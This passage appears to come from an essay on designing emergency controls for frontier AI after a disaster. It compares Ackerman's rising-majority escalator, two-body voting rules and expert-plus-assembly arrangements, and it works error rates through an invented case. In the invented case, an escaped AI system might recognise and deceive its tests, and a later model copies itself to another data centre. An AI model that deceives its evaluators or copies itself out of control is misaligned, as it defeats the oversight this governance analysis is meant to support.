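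Ackerman expected the rising threshold to make the government milder from the start, because it would soon need votes from the opposition. The scheme also lets cautious legislators vote for the emergency after the attack, when it would pass anyway, and later oppose extending it on the grounds that they have already supported it twice. Once the threshold reaches 80%, 21% of the legislature is enough to block an extension. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with complete and immediate access to the government's documents.

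American law does almost the opposite. According to Democracy Journal's *Rebalancing National Security*, presidents can renew a declared emergency with a signature, and have often done so for years or decades. Congress was supposed to consider ending each emergency every six months, but ignored this requirement for more than forty years. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has in practice needed enough votes to override a veto in order to end an emergency. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, short of the two thirds it needed.

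Rising majorities would prevent this, but they would also remove protection against a real, lasting danger. Suppose the nine independent members vote on each renewal of the ban, and the danger persists throughout.

| Renewal | Share required | Votes out of nine | Chance that the ban has survived so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | over 50% | 5 | 90% |
| Second | 60% | 6 | 66% |
| Third | 70% | 7 | 30% |
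| Fourth | 80% | 8 | 6% |

The last column assumes that the members judge afresh at each vote. If nobody ever changed their mind, the ban would still survive all four votes only 20% of the time. The fourth vote comes after six or seven months, about as long as Cole, in *The priority of morality*, expects emergencies to last under the scheme without an extraordinary consensus. In the invented case, the ban has lasted three years.

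Ackerman accepts that support of 80% can't last in a divided society unless terrorists keep striking with devastating effect. He considers this acceptable for terrorism because attacks like those of 2001 don't threaten the survival of a strong democracy. Someone who believes that a second AI disaster could destroy civilisation would find it harder to accept. An effective ban would also come to look unnecessary, because it would prevent the repeated disasters that could keep support above 80%.

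Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, made a similar objection about terrorism. They thought that much of the most useful work, such as translating and collating intelligence, was dull and constant, so the government might need narrow, permanent powers rather than sweeping temporary ones. They called the escalator "short when it needs to be long". The objection applies well to AI, where inspections of large data centres and a duty to report incidents could continue as ordinary law after the ban and the monopoly had ended. Cole likewise thinks the escalator might end emergencies on time, but points out that a time limit doesn't settle which powers a government should have in the meantime.

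Minow (2006), in *The Constitution as Black Box During National Emergencies*, doubted that resistance to emergency powers grows with time. Congress renewed the Patriot Act, which had expanded government surveillance powers, more than four years after the September 11 attacks and made most of its provisions permanent. She also noted that an ordinary law could not protect the escalator of rising majorities, since a simple majority could repeal it just before a vote that required a larger one. The founders of a ruling body could address this by requiring the same majority to change the rule as the rule itself requires, along with the consent of states outside the coalition.

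*Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule, 2006) argues that if panic and self-interest drive politicians to take too much power, as Ackerman fears, they are unlikely to adopt the strict limit he proposes. This is a good objection to proposing the escalator after a disaster, but it is weaker if politicians agree on the escalator years earlier.

Rising majorities would be safer for the project's exemption than for the ban. Each year the exemption could need more votes, say five, then six, then seven, while the ban stayed under a constant rule. The directors would find it harder to keep their monopoly, but the rising threshold wouldn't end the ban while the danger was still real. Another part of Ackerman's scheme would also suit the exemption better than the ban. After an emergency lapses, a new one at first needs as many votes as the last renewal, and the threshold then falls every two months.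 This would stop the coalition from simply restoring the monopoly a week after losing it. Under the same rule, restoring a lapsed ban would require eight of the nine members to agree just when someone had discovered a new danger.

### Two bodies instead of one

Adding a second body can change the balance of errors without requiring a supermajority in either body. Suppose two nine-member bodies each decide by simple majority, and each is wrong 9.9% of the time, independently of the other.

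If both bodies must agree to end the controls, they end them wrongly only when both are wrong, which happens about 1.0% of the time (0.099 × 0.099). But they end them correctly only when both are right, which happens 81.2% of the time (0.901 × 0.901), so wrongful continuation rises to 18.8%. If either body can end the controls alone, the rate of wrongful ending is 18.8% and the rate of wrongful continuation is about 1.0%. The last two rows use the same assumptions about misleading evidence as before, but with both bodies reading the same evidence.

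| | Wrongful ending | Wrongful continuation |
|---|---|---|
| One body, independent members | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Both must agree to end | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| Either may end | 18.8% | 1.0% |
| Both must agree, shared evidence | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Either may end, shared evidence | 19.9% | 16.1% |

When the two bodies have separate evidence, requiring both to agree produces fewer errors of both kinds than requiring six votes in a single body, though partly because eighteen people vote instead of nine. Most of this benefit disappears when the bodies share evidence, as they would if the project gave both the same report. In that case, a single body would be wrong 18.0% of the time, and adding a second would reduce wrongful endings by less than two percentage points.

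Capture matters even more than honest mistakes. If both bodies must agree to end the controls, the holder of emergency control can keep it indefinitely by capturing one of them. If either body can end the controls alone, the holder has to capture both, but a company that wants the controls lifted has to capture only one. Both arrangements exist in real constitutions. In Germany, a state of defence continues until majorities in both houses of parliament vote to end it, a rule that Ackerman regrets. In the Philippines, either Congress or the Supreme Court can end martial law.

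In the most familiar combination, experts establish the facts and states decide, as at the IAEA. Each group does the job it does best, but the arrangement can easily turn into a rule that both must agree to end the controls. Suppose an expert panel is wrong 9.9% of the time, and the board of states accepts four out of five findings that the danger has passed. Wrongful endings then fall to 7.9%, but wrongful continuations rise to 27.9%, nearly three times the panel's own error rate. The result is less accurate on balance because the states reject correct findings as often as incorrect ones.

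The problem gets worse when each government has a veto. Under Finke's proposal, the NATO countries and China must all agree on the conditions for relaxing the limit on computing power. If each of these 33 governments would independently accept a sound set of conditions 90% of the time, all of them would accept it only 3% of the time. Finke suggests that it could be enough for a chosen group of governments to agree instead. Five governments would all agree 59% of the time, but the choice of the five would matter a great deal.

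A finding could instead take effect unless a board of states votes to reject it. World Trade Organization members have handled rulings in trade disputes this way since 1995, with a panel's report taking effect unless every government present agrees to reject it, including the one that won. Requiring unanimity would be too strict for a finding on AI, because the board might need to overturn a terrible mistake by the experts. The board could have thirty days to reject the finding by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the states inside the coalition and a majority of those outside it.

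Combining experts with a citizens' assembly works differently because the two groups answer different questions. Experts estimate the chance of another disaster, which has a correct answer even if nobody knows it. The assembly decides what level of risk is acceptable, which may not have one. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention this objection about some political choices. An assembly that disagrees with the experts isn't necessarily wrong, so the error rates describe this combination only roughly. The assembly's approval adds consent, as when Irish voters confirmed their citizens' assembly's recommendation on abortion, but it adds little accuracy if the members learn all their facts from the same experts.

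### The invented case under one combined design

The founders can use one of these rules for the ban and another for the project's exemption from it. Suppose years before the disaster, governments appointed nine experts through several institutions, gave them secure funding and a right to see the project's records, and set the highest acceptable yearly chance of another disaster at 2%. A new citizens' assembly meets each year after the experts report.

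| Decision | Who decides | If they don't approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the project's exemption by a year | Majorities of the experts and of the assembly | The exemption lapses, but defence work may continue under inspection |
| Loosen or end the ban | Majorities of the experts and of the assembly | The ban continues for everyone |
| Reimpose the ban for 30 days | A majority of the experts | There is no new ban |
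| Keep the new ban for longer | Majorities of states inside and outside the coalition | The new ban lapses |

Either body can therefore end the monopoly, but both must agree to lift the ban. If their errors were independent, the project would wrongly keep its exemption in 1.0% of annual rulings, and the ban would wrongly end in 1.0%. There would also be an 18.8% chance of wrongly ending the exemption, which would interrupt some of the project's research, and an 18.8% chance of wrongly keeping the ban, which would delay other companies by a year.

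The fifteen governments impose the ban immediately after the disaster, without waiting for a vote. The project may start training once the coalition has paid its deposit and opened the project's test records. If no ruling body exists yet, the design has failed, because the coalition will appoint its own judges.

At the end of the first year, eight of the nine experts find that lifting the ban would create a 6% yearly chance of another disaster. The assembly also hears from the ninth expert, then votes to keep the ban and extend the exemption. The second year goes much the same way, with an estimate of 4%. Another reasonable method might have given 1.5%, and no one could tell that from a vote of eight to one.

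In the third year the directors report that the danger persists but hand over only a summary. The experts refuse to approve another extension without the full results, so the directors produce them to save their exemption. Two teams of engineers repeat the tests and find that the new defences stop the escaped system. Six experts conclude that the yearly chance would be 1.5% if outside companies trained models under inspection, but 5% if anyone could publish them. Three think both figures are too low.

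The assembly questions experts from both sides and votes 58 to 42 to allow inspected training. It also refuses to extend the project's exemption, so the project must follow the same rules as everyone else. Publication stays banned. If both teams relied on a testing method that the escaped system could recognise and deceive, all six experts could be wrong for the same reason. The assembly would probably repeat their error, because it learned its facts from them. Chatbots that members used before the sessions could also have influenced the narrow vote.

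The coalition could then try to restore its monopoly through a licensing scheme. To prevent this, the founding agreement could define emergency controls to include any rule that lets only one project train frontier models, and let the affected companies take disputes to an outside court. The coalition might still get round the definition, for example by giving a second licence to a company that the project controls.

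Eight months later, inspectors find that a company's new model has copied itself to another data centre. The experts reimpose the ban for thirty days by seven votes to two, but the states outside the coalition suspect that the project arranged the incident and refuse to extend the ban. It lapses before the investigation ends. The directors might also have ignored the earlier ruling and continued training in secret. In that case, the experts and the assembly would need governments willing to inspect the project's data centres and cut off their electricity, and the governments most able to do this may belong to the coalition.
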